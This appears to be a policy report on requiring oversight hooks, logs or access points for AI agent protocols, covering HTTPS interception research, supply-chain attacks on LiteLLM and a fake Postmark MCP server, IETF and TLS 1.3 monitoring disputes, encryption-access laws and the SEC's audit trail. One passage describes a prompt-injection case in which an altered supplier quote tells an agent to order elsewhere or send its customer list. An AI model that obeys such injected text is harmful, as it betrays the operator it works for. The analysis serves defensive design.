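The largest study, and probably the most relevant to agents, is *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017). It examined ordinary business antivirus programs and network equipment that decrypt web traffic to look for malicious content. These products sit between the browser and the website, much like a gateway that decrypts agents' messages.

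A website can often detect interception. When a browser connects, it gives its name and offers a list of encryption options, and each browser's list is distinctive. If a connection is labeled as Firefox but offers options that Firefox has never supported, another program has probably intercepted it. Durumeric and colleagues applied this test for a week at each of three services in 2015 and 2016. The last three columns of the table give shares of the intercepted connections.

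| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Made weaker | Severely broken | Made stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, US traffic | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

"Severely broken" means that an attacker on the network could intercept and decrypt the connection. Company network equipment did worst. Among the shopping-site connections that passed through it, 62.3% became weaker and 58.1% were severely broken. (The paper's introduction gives higher figures for weakened connections than its results do, and the table uses the results.)

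Durumeric and colleagues also directly tested 12 pieces of company network equipment. With default settings, 11 weakened connections and five had severe flaws. Three didn't check websites' certificates properly. If the hotel's gateway had that flaw, it could connect to an impostor's server instead of the payment company's and hand over the agent's access token. The agent couldn't detect this, because it would check only the gateway's own certificate.

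Interception did help some people with outdated browsers, because the product's connection to the website was more secure than the one their browser would have made. The zero for Firefox is a little misleading, since the Firefox versions in the sample already had the top grade and couldn't improve. More importantly, Durumeric and colleagues measured weak encryption, not actual attacks, and didn't count the malicious files that the products blocked. We therefore know that these products harmed security in some ways, but not whether the companies using them would have been safer without them.

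Durumeric and colleagues reported the flaws to manufacturers in August 2016. Some, including Avast and Fortinet, fixed problems that year. Many never replied, and several said secure settings were the customer's responsibility. The percentages are ten years old and probably out of date, but the causes could easily recur. Manufacturers had shipped careless default settings and encryption software that was sometimes years old, and customers hadn't corrected them. A law requiring every operator to have a gateway wouldn't make anyone fix its settings.

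### Attacks on AI suppliers in 2025 and 2026

The attack on LiteLLM, which some companies run as a gateway to several AI models, shows how an attack on one supplier can reach thousands of companies. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026), the attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing new versions, and through it obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials.

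On 24 March 2026, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. These contained code to steal credentials and install a backdoor, according to an official Python security advisory republished by Openwall (2026). The targets included cloud credentials, server login keys, and Kubernetes secrets. Trend Micro (2026) told anyone who had updated that day to assume the attackers had their keys. Like the Athens intruders, the attackers gave themselves away by mistake, when a bug in their code crashed the machines it ran on.

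LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer write in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the site that distributes Python packages, quarantined them. Heise online reports more than five hours, apparently counting until PyPI deleted them. At the package's rate of about 3.4 million downloads a day, 40 minutes would mean roughly 94,000 downloads and the longer period about 760,000. These figures don't count victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and some would have requested an older version.

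OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, puts the total exposed at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. It is less clear how many of them lost data. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed it was among thousands of companies affected. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed online reports that the breach might have exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

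According to its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM published a clean version on 30 March, using a new release system with isolated environments and stronger checks.

Monitoring didn't cause this attack, and any popular package could have carried the same code. But a program that connects a company to several AI services usually has the keys to those services, or runs close to them, which makes it a better target than a program that draws charts.

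The fake email tool postmark-mcp was more like an illegal wiretap. In September 2025, someone published an MCP server under the name of Postmark, a company that sends email for businesses. Postmark confirmed that it had no involvement in the package. Fifteen versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 began sending a blind copy of every email to an outside server. Koi Security, which discovered this, found that the impostor had copied Postmark's genuine code and added one line.

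SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package was downloaded 1,500 times a week. Koi's claim that it stole thousands of emails is plausible, but Koi sells security products and nobody outside the company seems to have counted the emails. Koi also says the tool was part of developers' daily work before it turned malicious. This is hard to reconcile with ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), which dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to only two days later. The exposed emails could have included password reset links, which would have let the thief take over other accounts.

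A hook in MCP probably wouldn't have revealed the theft. If the hotel's agent had used this server to email a supplier, a gateway between the agent and the server would have recorded a normal request with one recipient, because the server added the second recipient afterwards. The hotel might have spotted the extra address in its email provider's records. Allowing only approved MCP servers would have been a better defence, provided the reviewer noticed that this one wasn't Postmark's.

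The breach at Mixpanel exposed much less. OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyse use of its developer website. Attackers got into some of Mixpanel's systems with a fraudulent text message, and Mixpanel detected them on 8 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). The attackers took limited information that could identify some of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI (2025) said the breach exposed no chats, requests to its models, passwords, keys or payment details.

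OpenAI had presumably never sent those things to Mixpanel. Attackers could have stolen far more from a logging company that received full copies of agents' messages, even if it had the same staff and defences.

### Why changing messages is riskier than copying them

An intruder who controls a hook that copies messages can learn the hotel's prices, its suppliers and its bank account number. One who controls a mutator can replace the supplier's account number with another. The hotel's agent would send a correct payment, the payment server would receive a valid request, and each company's log would look normal by itself. The hotel would discover the change only if it compared the two logs or the supplier complained.

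A mutator that handles incoming messages may be even more dangerous, because an AI model reads the mutator's output. Someone who altered the supplier's quote could add a sentence telling the agent to order from a different company, or to send its customer list with the next message. An ordinary accounting program would ignore such a sentence, but a model might follow it. The intruder could then influence actions that never pass through the hook, such as commands on the agent's own machine.

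Validators are in between. An intruder who controlled one could approve a fraudulent payment or block every order the hotel placed, but couldn't rewrite a payment.

Abelson and colleagues describe a similar danger with encryption. Modern systems often use the same key to keep a message private and to prove that nobody has altered it. A third party that gets this key to read messages can also forge them. The hotel's agent could guard against this by digitally signing the payment before it reached any mutator, using a key that the mutator didn't have. The payment server could then refuse a changed version. But it would also refuse harmless changes, such as removing a guest's name, unless the two companies had agreed which fields a mutator could alter.

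However, a hook that only copies messages can still give an intruder the power to act, because agents' messages often carry credentials. An agent works while nobody is there to type a password, so it needs credentials that are ready to use. It normally sends an access token with each request to prove that it's allowed to use a tool. Credentials also appear in the content of messages. An agent that sets up an email account may receive a password as the result of a tool call, and one that fixes software may read a file full of keys. An intruder who copies a working token may be able to make payments with it.

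Tokens that expire within an hour limit the damage from an old log but not from a live feed. The hotel can also remove credentials before it stores a message. This works well for the header where the token normally goes, but less well for a password in the middle of a paragraph, which a filter may miss. The program that removes the credentials has to handle them first, so an intruder inside that program could still take them.

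### One shared component or 10,000 separate ones?

Suppose 10,000 operators must each have a monitoring point, and any monitoring point has a 1% chance of a breach each year. If every operator runs a separate one and the breaches are independent, an average of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 operators are exposed each year. If they all rely on one shared component, the average is still 100, but each year there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 are exposed and a 99% chance that none are.

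| | Separate monitors | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Average number exposed per year | 100 | 100 |
| Number exposed in most years | About 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Number exposed in a bad year | About 130 | 10,000 |
| Chance that all are exposed at once within ten years | Practically zero | 9.6% |

Each operator has the same 1% risk under either system, so the hotel's owner might reasonably not care which one the hotel uses. Society has more reason to care, because 10,000 breaches on one day may do more than 100 times the harm of 100 breaches. A payment company can help 100 customers replace their keys by the evening, but probably not 10,000, and thieves could send payments from all of their accounts in the meantime.

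If harm grew with the square of the number of operators exposed at once, the shared component would cause about 99 times as much harm on average as the separate monitors. To do no worse than them, it would need a breach risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year instead of 1 in 100. Real harm may grow more slowly, but the two systems would cause equal harm on average only if harm were strictly proportional to the number of operators exposed.

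A shared component and a single hotel are also unlikely to face the same risk. A shared component can pay for a full-time security team, which most hotels can't. If that team cut the risk to 0.1%, the average number of operators affected would fall to ten a year, a big improvement, although all 10,000 would be affected together in the one year in a thousand when it failed. But attackers will spend much more effort on a target that gives them access to 10,000 companies than on a single hotel. Nobody has good figures for either effect, so it's hard to say which is larger.

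Separate monitors may also share a weakness. If 6,000 of the 10,000 operators install the same free package, one malicious update could reach thousands of them, as happened with LiteLLM. A thief could then get into many of their gateways and logs at once, even though each operator runs its own.

A standard can define the format of oversight messages without creating this problem, because different companies can write their own software for it. A flaw in the standard itself would still affect them all. The danger grows if nearly everyone uses the same code, which could easily happen if the MCP project added a hook to its main software development kits.

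Operators can reduce the risk from shared code by staggering their updates. A hotel that waited a week before installing new versions would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM release, but it would also get urgent security fixes a week late.

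## How have standards bodies and legislatures answered the security objection?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core standards, has refused since 2000 to design for wiretapping. Some legislatures have compromised by requiring companies to provide access but forbidding weaknesses that would expose every user. Australia has had such a law since 2018, and Canada's Senate passed a similar bill on 3 December 2026. The UK can order companies to keep the ability to remove their own encryption, and in November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that Apple had received such an order. These responses don't settle much for agent protocols, because the IETF's refusal doesn't cover most of the hooks people have proposed for agents, and the laws' bans on weaknesses mainly protect encryption, which an agent hook may not need to break.

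### The IETF's refusal

The question came up because telephone calls were moving to the internet. Telephone standards bodies were already adding wiretap features, partly because laws like CALEA required them. Some members of an IETF group working on phone switches asked whether they should do the same. The IETF set up a mailing list, which nearly 500 people joined, and debated the issue at a meeting in Washington. Very few people spoke strongly in favour of adding wiretap features, many spoke against it, and a sizeable part of the audience abstained.

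In *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, the IETF (2000) said it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. Wiretap laws differ between countries, so it thought national bodies could handle them better. It also expected wiretap features to weaken protocols by making them more complex, an argument that Abelson and colleagues later developed. Because a wiretap has to work without alerting the sender, designers could promise privacy only while nobody used the feature.

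The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, and it wanted anyone who built a wiretap system to publish the design. Cisco later described its own system in an IETF document, with a note from the IETF's leadership referring readers to the 2000 policy for why such designs don't become standards. Tom Cross could find flaws in Cisco's design because it had been published, so in that case publication probably did more for security than the IETF's refusal to standardize wiretap designs.

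### Which agent hooks would count as wiretapping?

Under the IETF's definition, wiretapping happens when information passes from one party to another, a third party receives it, and all of these conditions hold:

1. The sender doesn't know about the third party.
2. None of the recipients know about the delivery to the third party.
3. The sender would normally expect only the recipients, or people obliged to keep the information confidential, to see it.
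4. The third party is deliberately targeting the sender or the recipient.

A "party" can be equipment acting on a person's behalf, which describes an AI agent fairly well. The tap can be legal or illegal, and it can happen live or use records stored for another purpose. The type of message doesn't matter either. The IETF's examples include EDI, a format that companies' computers have long used to exchange orders and invoices.

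The hotel's own gateway isn't a wiretap, because the hotel knows about it both when its agent sends a payment and when it receives a supplier's quote, even though the supplier may not know. The IETF gives the similar example of someone who passes on a private email.

An A2A extension that both agents declare is even less like a wiretap, because both companies know about it and neither can expect the messages to stay between them.

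The IETF refused to design secret access for an authority. If police get copies of the hotel's messages from the cloud company that hosts its agent, and neither the hotel nor the supplier knows, all four conditions hold, even if a court ordered it.

The definition leaves out some kinds of access that many companies would dislike. If the hotel knows that a regulator has a live feed from its gateway, the feed isn't wiretapping, even if the supplier doesn't know. A feed from every agent in the country also fails the fourth condition, because it targets nobody in particular. It would become wiretapping once somebody filtered it for a particular company's messages.

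After Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, the IETF addressed mass collection separately. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded the IETF's consensus that protocol designers should, where they can, make indiscriminate, very large-scale monitoring of content or metadata more expensive or impossible. It defines an attack as anything that subverts the intent of the people communicating without their agreement, regardless of motive. A protocol can't prevent monitoring by criminals while allowing it by a well-meaning government, because both would use the same techniques.

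Farrell and Tschofenig accept that some monitoring is useful, for example to filter spam or manage networks, and that protecting privacy shouldn't make networks unmanageable. The hotel's gateway would presumably count as network management. A national feed of agents' metadata looks much more like what they call an attack, even if a law authorised it.

### The dispute over TLS 1.3

The IETF has also turned down monitoring that both ends of a connection would have known about, in a dispute over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, including most agent messages. In older versions, a server could use one long-lived key for many connections. Banks and other large companies gave copies of this key to monitoring equipment to decrypt traffic inside their data centres. TLS 1.3 requires forward secrecy, so each connection gets a fresh key and the old equipment can no longer decrypt the traffic.

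In *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center* (November 2016), Fenter and Witty asked the IETF's TLS working group to help standardise a replacement method for monitoring encrypted data-centre traffic. In *Why Enterprises Need Out-of-Band TLS Decryption* (2018), Fenter called this monitoring "mission critical" for troubleshooting and security. Under an early proposal, servers would have reused one key without clients knowing. When the group's chairs asked in July 2017 whether to work on data-centre visibility, attendees were evenly split, according to Russ's summary (2017).

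Housley and Droms (2018), in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter*, tried to answer the critics with a version that needed both ends' consent:

1. The company creates a pair of keys, gives the public one to its server and the private one to its monitoring tools.
2. A client that accepts monitoring includes an empty marker when it starts a connection.
3. If the server also agrees, it encrypts the connection's secrets so that only the monitoring tools can read them, and puts them in its reply.
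4. The tools use those secrets to decrypt the traffic.

The tools could read a connection but couldn't impersonate either end. Housley and Droms argued that ordinary logs weren't good enough, because developers can't predict every problem and administrators turn off much of the logging to save resources. Decrypting everything at proxies, which work much like gateways, would be expensive and slow. The complaints about logging could also apply to a law that relied only on companies' own logs of their agents.

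The IETF (2018) minutes of the March 2018 meeting record many objections to the proposal. The client couldn't know who held the monitoring key, and the key's manager could share it with any number of others. One participant warned that governments might force operators to hand over keys. Another asked what the point was if browsers didn't want the feature. Other objections were that nobody had analysed the proposal's security as thoroughly as that of TLS 1.3, and that companies could already inspect traffic by installing their own certificates. The group found "no consensus to adopt" the proposal.

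Housley and Droms's design wasn't wiretapping under the IETF's definition, because both ends had to agree to the monitoring. Many objections were about whether the monitoring would stay inside one company's data centre, and Housley and Droms acknowledged that their design couldn't guarantee a limit on how far the keys would spread. An oversight hook in MCP would raise a similar doubt, however carefully its designers described the intended use.

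### ETSI's one-sided version

The European standards body ETSI published its own variant of TLS 1.3, called "eTLS", in October 2018. ETSI (2018) described it as "created by industry, for industry", to help companies detect attacks, troubleshoot and comply with rules while using TLS 1.3. It also argued that, without such an option, companies might block TLS 1.3 and force users back to older, less secure versions.

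ETSI's *Middlebox Security Protocol* (2019), a later revision, has the server reuse one key across many connections. The server's certificate must indicate who may receive that key. An optional annex lets a company omit this notice if it has told whoever runs the client another way, such as through a condition of using the network. ETSI calls the design "1-sided" because one end turns on monitoring and the other can object only by ending the communication. The design works with any ordinary TLS 1.3 client.

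The IETF rejected a design that needed consent from both the client and the server, and seven months later ETSI published one that needed only the server's. ETSI had been working on its variant since 2017, so the IETF's rejection didn't cause it, but neither did it stop ETSI from publishing.

The reception was mostly hostile, at least among internet engineers. Moriarty and Rescorla (2017), in *IETF Security Area Director Concerns with McTLS*, had asked ETSI not to use the name TLS for an earlier project. In December 2018 the IETF's security directors (IETF, 2018) objected to the name again and wrote that the static key violated TLS 1.3's basic assumptions. ETSI renamed its variant Enterprise Transport Security. EFF objected to the loss of forward secrecy and recommended logging at the server, which can leave out passwords.

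The data-centre operators eventually got at least some of what they wanted without the IETF's help. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025) is a NIST guide published almost nine years after the operators' first request. NIST's *Now Available* reports that the agency and private companies demonstrated several ways to monitor traffic inside a company's own data centre while using TLS 1.3. This suggests that a hotel that wants to read its own agents' messages may not need a new feature in the protocol.

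### Laws that require access but forbid systemic weakness

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets authorities order a company to help with an investigation or to build a new capability. An order must not make the company "implement or build a systemic weakness, or a systemic vulnerability" into electronic protection such as encryption, and it must not stop the company from fixing one. A weakness is systemic if it affects "a whole class of technology", but not if the company introduces it selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Even a targeted weakness is unlawful if it is likely to jeopardise the security of other people's information.

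Canada is close to passing something similar. The government first proposed it in June 2025 as part of Bill C-2, and the current version is Bill C-22. According to *加拿大 C-22 法案的參議院委員會審查與加密弱點的爭論* (anoni.net, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of the debate, C-22 would let the government require communications and internet companies to build capabilities to help police, and to store metadata. A company wouldn't have to comply if doing so would introduce a "systemic vulnerability", one that affects a whole class of products or many users rather than only a single target.

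The public safety minister said that breaking encryption was "off limits" apart from a "minor opening" in extenuating circumstances. Geist (2026) reports in *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* that police complained the encryption provisions barely changed what they could obtain, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups thought the provisions put every user at risk.

In October, Senator Yuen Pau Woo brought AI agents into the debate. In *Bill C-22*, Woo cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that had emerged since the House of Commons passed the bill in June, and argued that the government hadn't shown that the benefits justified the extra risk. Woo later proposed an amendment to stop the government from using the relevant part of the bill to make companies decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection, but it lost 49 to 13. *I Obviously Believe It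 Can* (Geist, 2026) reports that the Senate then passed the bill 58 to 6 and sent it back to the Commons with modest changes.

Geist found the arguments against the amendment inconsistent, because the bill's supporters called the amendment both unnecessary and harmful to investigations. If the bill already prevented everything Woo wanted to prevent, the amendment couldn't have done much harm. A supporter could reply that, unlike the existing safeguard, the amendment would have protected a single suspect's data that the company could decrypt without affecting anyone else. But the supporter would then have to drop the claim that the amendment was unnecessary.

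### The UK and Apple

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 does not ban systemic weaknesses. It lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that this can include the ability to remove encryption the company itself applied. The Home Secretary must consider whether a notice is technically feasible and what it would cost, and a senior judge (a Judicial Commissioner) must approve it.

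In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a UK order about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud data with keys only the user holds. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK and challenged the order. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand, but the Financial Times reported that the UK issued a new order in September. Apple's first case ended after a "change of circumstances", and the company brought a second in July 2026.

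The UK government would neither confirm nor deny that it had served Apple with a secret encryption notice until the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it in a judgment of 19 November (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The tribunal hasn't yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect the main hearing in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help police (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

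UK users who hadn't already turned on Advanced Data Protection still can't get it. Apple apparently responded to the order by withdrawing this security feature from the entire country, which affected far more people than the suspects police wanted to investigate. A maker of AI agents might respond to an interception requirement in the same way.

### Can a ban on systemic weakness do its job?

The effectiveness of a ban on systemic vulnerabilities depends on the process for deciding what counts as systemic. In Australia, the Attorney-General decides whether to order a new capability. A company can first ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, which the Attorney-General must consider but doesn't have to follow. Canada's government says that under Bill C-22 a company can decline if it concludes that it can't comply without creating a systemic vulnerability, and that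 an independent Intelligence Commissioner must approve ministerial orders in advance. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, considers the bill's safeguards flexible and badly defined. In *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III*, whose subtitle begins "Backdoors by Another Name", Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) are also sceptical of the safeguard.

Engineers usually can't make their objections public. Australia can imprison people for up to five years for disclosing an order without permission. In the UK, a company can request a review by a Judicial Commissioner and a technical board and then appeal to the tribunal, but it must keep the notice's existence and contents secret unless the Home Secretary permits disclosure. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that the UK had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general, but not discuss the details with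 Congress. If Apple couldn't explain the problem to Congress, independent security researchers had little chance of checking it.

Public reviews don't show whether these clauses work, and we'll never hear about any bad orders they may have stopped. Australia's national security law monitor, James Renwick, recommended in 2020 that an independent body approve compulsory orders and that parliament clarify the definition of systemic weakness. The UK tribunal hasn't ruled on the substance of Apple's case, and Canada's bill isn't law yet.

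Australia's ban might not cover agent hooks, because it applies to the weakening of electronic protection. A gateway reads messages after decrypting them with the hotel's own keys, so a law could demand a copy without weakening any encryption. The FBI breach showed that thieves can steal surveillance data from the authority that collects it, so a ban that worked for agents would also have to cover access points and stored records.

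A broader ban could have the opposite problem. A live access point in MCP's standard software would reach nearly every agent that uses it, so it would come very close to being a weakness in "a whole class of technology". A government could reply that a properly secured access point isn't a weakness, and that it is selective because an authority switches it on for one agent at a time. Critics would answer that every copy contains the code, just as Vodafone's switches contained interception software even where nobody had ordered a tap. The wording alone doesn't settle the dispute, so the law would need to specify who decides and whether outsiders can test the access point first.

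### Who governs agent protocols, and what if they refuse?

The IETF's refusal doesn't bind MCP or A2A, because the IETF controls neither protocol. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and A2A has since joined it there. MCP's maintainers decide which proposals to accept. Several people have submitted drafts on agents to the IETF, and if it adopted one, the designers would have to be ready to explain how they had considered pervasive monitoring. MCP's maintainers have no comparable rule, and their interceptor group is already working on hooks for operators.

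If a legislature required a secret access point and the protocol's maintainers refused to specify one, the law could still bind the companies that sell or run agents. These companies could add it to their own products, since the protocol would not prevent it. Another standards body could also write the specification, as ETSI did for TLS.

MCP and A2A are open source, so a government could also back a fork, an altered copy of either project. If the fork kept the same message format, its agents could probably communicate with ordinary ones, just as ETSI's servers worked with ordinary TLS clients. The linen supplier might never learn that the hotel's software was different. This compatibility would make a mandate easier to introduce, but it would also let one country use its access point to reach the messages of companies elsewhere.

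If the maintainers accepted a mandatory access point, developers who objected could also publish a fork without it. A law would have the most effect on the few large companies whose programs many people use to run agents, because a regulator can find and fine them. It would have much less effect on someone with a forked copy at home.

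## What forms could a requirement take, and how do they compare?

Lawmakers who want oversight of agents' messages have about five options, from a voluntary standard to live access for an authority. Records that operators keep cover the most activity and put little data in any one place, but they seldom stop a bad payment in time. A built-in hook can stop the payment if the agent uses the protocol and the operator has switched it on. Live access would let an authority step in during an incident, but a breach would expose far more companies. US financial regulators have tried something close to several of these options and spent years arguing about who should pay and who should hold the data.

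### Five options

- Voluntary standard: the law requires nothing new. A protocol's maintainers publish a format for hooks, and companies use it if they want to.
- Operator records: each operator must keep records that are good enough to reconstruct what its agents did. It can do this by any technical means.
- Built-in hook: anyone who publishes a protocol for agents, or sells a product that runs them, must include a point where the operator can copy, check or block messages. The operator controls the hook and may leave it off.
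- Access after an incident: operators keep records as above. After a defined event, such as a loss over a set amount, an independent assessor or a regulator can demand the records of the agents involved.
- Live access: an authority receives agents' messages as they travel, or soon afterwards, without waiting for anything to go wrong.

Suppose the hotel's agent pays €3,700 for a €370 order. Under a voluntary standard, the hotel catches the mistake only if it chose to set up a check. If records are required, an accountant can probably find the error at the end of the month. A built-in hook could hold the payment if the hotel had switched it on and written a rule comparing payments with quotes.

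No assessor would investigate a single €3,330 error. But if the same software fault had overcharged 500 hotels, an assessor with access to their records could trace the fault to its source. An authority with live access might notice the pattern that same afternoon, but only if it was looking for it.

### How the options compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the incidents, costs and break-ins in earlier sections.

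| Option | Coverage | Speed of detection | Exposure if breached | Privacy | Cost to small developers | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Companies that choose it | Seconds to never | One operator's data | Operator decides | None | Nothing to avoid |
| Operator records | Actions of every agent the operator knows about | Days to months | One operator's records | Data stays with operator | Low | Changing protocol doesn't help, moving abroad might |
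| Built-in hook | Traffic through the protocol or product | Seconds, if in use | One operator's live traffic, or many if they share code | Data stays with operator | Moderate, and hard on unpaid maintainers | Easy, through another protocol or an altered copy |
| Access after an incident | Same as operator records | Weeks, but lessons can spread | Operators' records and the assessor's case files | Outsiders read a limited set | Low until an incident | Same as operator records, or by destroying them |
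| Live access | Traffic through the access point | Seconds to days, if someone is looking | Many companies at once | Outsiders can read innocent traffic | High | Easy, through another protocol or an altered copy |

Operator records have broad coverage because the duty applies to whatever the agent does, including its use of command lines and ordinary websites, where most of the activity in the 2026 incidents took place. But an operator can't log an agent it doesn't know about. Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organisations now use agents without approval, so actual coverage may be much lower than a company's official list of agents suggests.

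Duties are harder to avoid when they apply to anyone doing business in a place, whatever software they use, than when they apply to a particular protocol. A developer can switch protocols in an afternoon, but a hotel in Lisbon can't move to another country. Small software companies can move more easily, so a regulator would probably have to reach them through their customers.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

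The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of orders for US shares and options. Brokers and exchanges must report each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order. The CAT is probably the closest existing equivalent to a national log of agents' messages, although agents' messages often lack the fixed fields that orders have.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, could already request data from brokers, an arrangement that resembles access after an incident. Since the late 1980s, brokers have responded in a standard format called the electronic blue sheet. But blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they can't reveal spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others. The exchanges also had separate audit trails. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other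 Audit Trails* (2026), merging these records was slow and error-prone, partly because some had no field in common.

In the CAT, every firm that handles an order gives it an identifier. The CAT's operator links these identifiers and assigns a single number to the whole chain, so a regulator can follow an order from the customer's broker to the exchange. A trace would do much the same for the towel purchase. Even this very expensive system doesn't work in real time, because the final, corrected links aren't ready until five days after the trade.

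The CAT also took a long time to build. The SEC proposed it in 2010, adopted the rule in 2012, approved a plan in 2016 and was told in July 2024 that the system was complete. The rule left the design to the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers. After repeated delays, the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* set out milestones with financial consequences for missing them.

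In 2016 the SEC estimated that the consolidated audit trail (CAT) would cost $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. Building the system had cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. The plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

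The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) gives the operator's figures for cloud fees, which were $136 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2024. The cost per event fell by about 30% over that time, but growing trading volume offset the savings. Agents' traffic could easily grow faster than trading did.

Spending fell once regulators accepted a less ambitious system, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The cuts approved in March let the operator delete data older than three years and relax some processing deadlines, according to FTF News' *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System*. The operator had drafted deeper cuts, worth $70–90 million a year, but didn't submit them because industry groups warned that parts of the plan would raise brokers' own costs.

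The security dispute has mostly been about customers' identities. The original plan was to collect names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020, and in January 2026 it ordered the deletion of names, addresses and dates of birth. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across several brokers through a coded identifier, but they must ask a broker for the customer's name. This change should also save $7 million to $9 million a year.

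It didn't satisfy the American Securities Association, an industry group that wants the coded identifier removed too. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the group pointed to an SEC employee who had let an adult son look at confidential enforcement files. The son posted a screenshot online. The files came from a different SEC system, not the CAT. But the CAT must support at least 3,000 users at once, and encryption can't stop any of them from showing someone else the screen.

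On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would still report much the same data, but directly to the SEC or a company it chose. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, puts the savings at more than $100 million a year. That is nearly two-thirds of the CAT's 2026 budget, so the figure probably includes earlier cuts.

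According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would also have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and comments on the proposal are open until 25 January 2027. Without accurate clocks, nobody can combine two companies' logs and tell which agent acted first.

Few of the organisations in this dispute want to abolish the CAT. FINRA (2026) calls the CAT's role essential. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, complains of privacy risks, insular decisions and cost overruns, yet it titled its response *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Funding has been harder to agree on. A federal appeals court threw out one funding scheme in 2025, the SEC approved another on 16 March 2026, and opponents went to court again eight days later. A law on agents' records would need to specify at the start who pays for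 any shared system.

### Drop copies

Investment funds, brokers and exchanges mostly send orders in a shared message format called FIX. When a fund places an order, the exchange replies that it has accepted, filled or rejected it. A drop copy is a duplicate of the order or the reply, which the exchange or broker sends over a separate connection to a risk or compliance system. The recipient may be the fund's own risk staff or the clearing firm, which has to pay if the fund can't.

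The recipient normally can't place or cancel orders over that connection, so a thief who broke into it could learn what the fund was buying but couldn't trade. FIX numbers its messages, so the recipient can tell when one is missing and ask for it again. The US wiretap standard lacked this precaution. Because the copy comes from the exchange or broker, a faulty trading program at the fund can't alter it.

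The payment company in the towel example could do the same. Each time an agent paid an invoice, the company's server would send a copy to the hotel's finance department by a route the agent couldn't reach. This would need no change to MCP. The interceptor group had a similar idea, the observer, but dropped it from its draft.

In the US, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and to give their surveillance staff immediate reports of the resulting trades. A drop copy is one way to deliver those reports. The rule is a useful model for agents because it specifies who must receive what information, and how quickly, but lets brokers choose the format and software.

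A copy doesn't stop anything, however. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight's system for monitoring its positions relied on people to notice trouble and raised no automatic alerts. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

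### When would a requirement pay?

A requirement is worth its cost if:

harm × coverage × share averted > breach chance × breach loss + running cost

Harm here means the yearly damage from agents' mistakes and misuse. Coverage is the share of that harm that passes through whatever the requirement monitors, and "share averted" is the share of covered harm that someone prevents or recovers.

All the figures below are invented. Suppose agents cause €500 million of harm a year across 10,000 operators. The voluntary standard is the baseline, so each row shows what a requirement would add.

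| Option | Coverage | Share averted | Benefit | Breach chance × loss | Running cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator records | 60% | 10% | €30m | 1% × €200m = €2m | €10m | +€18m |
| Built-in hook | 25% | 30% | €37.5m | 1% × €400m = €4m | €20m | +€13.5m |
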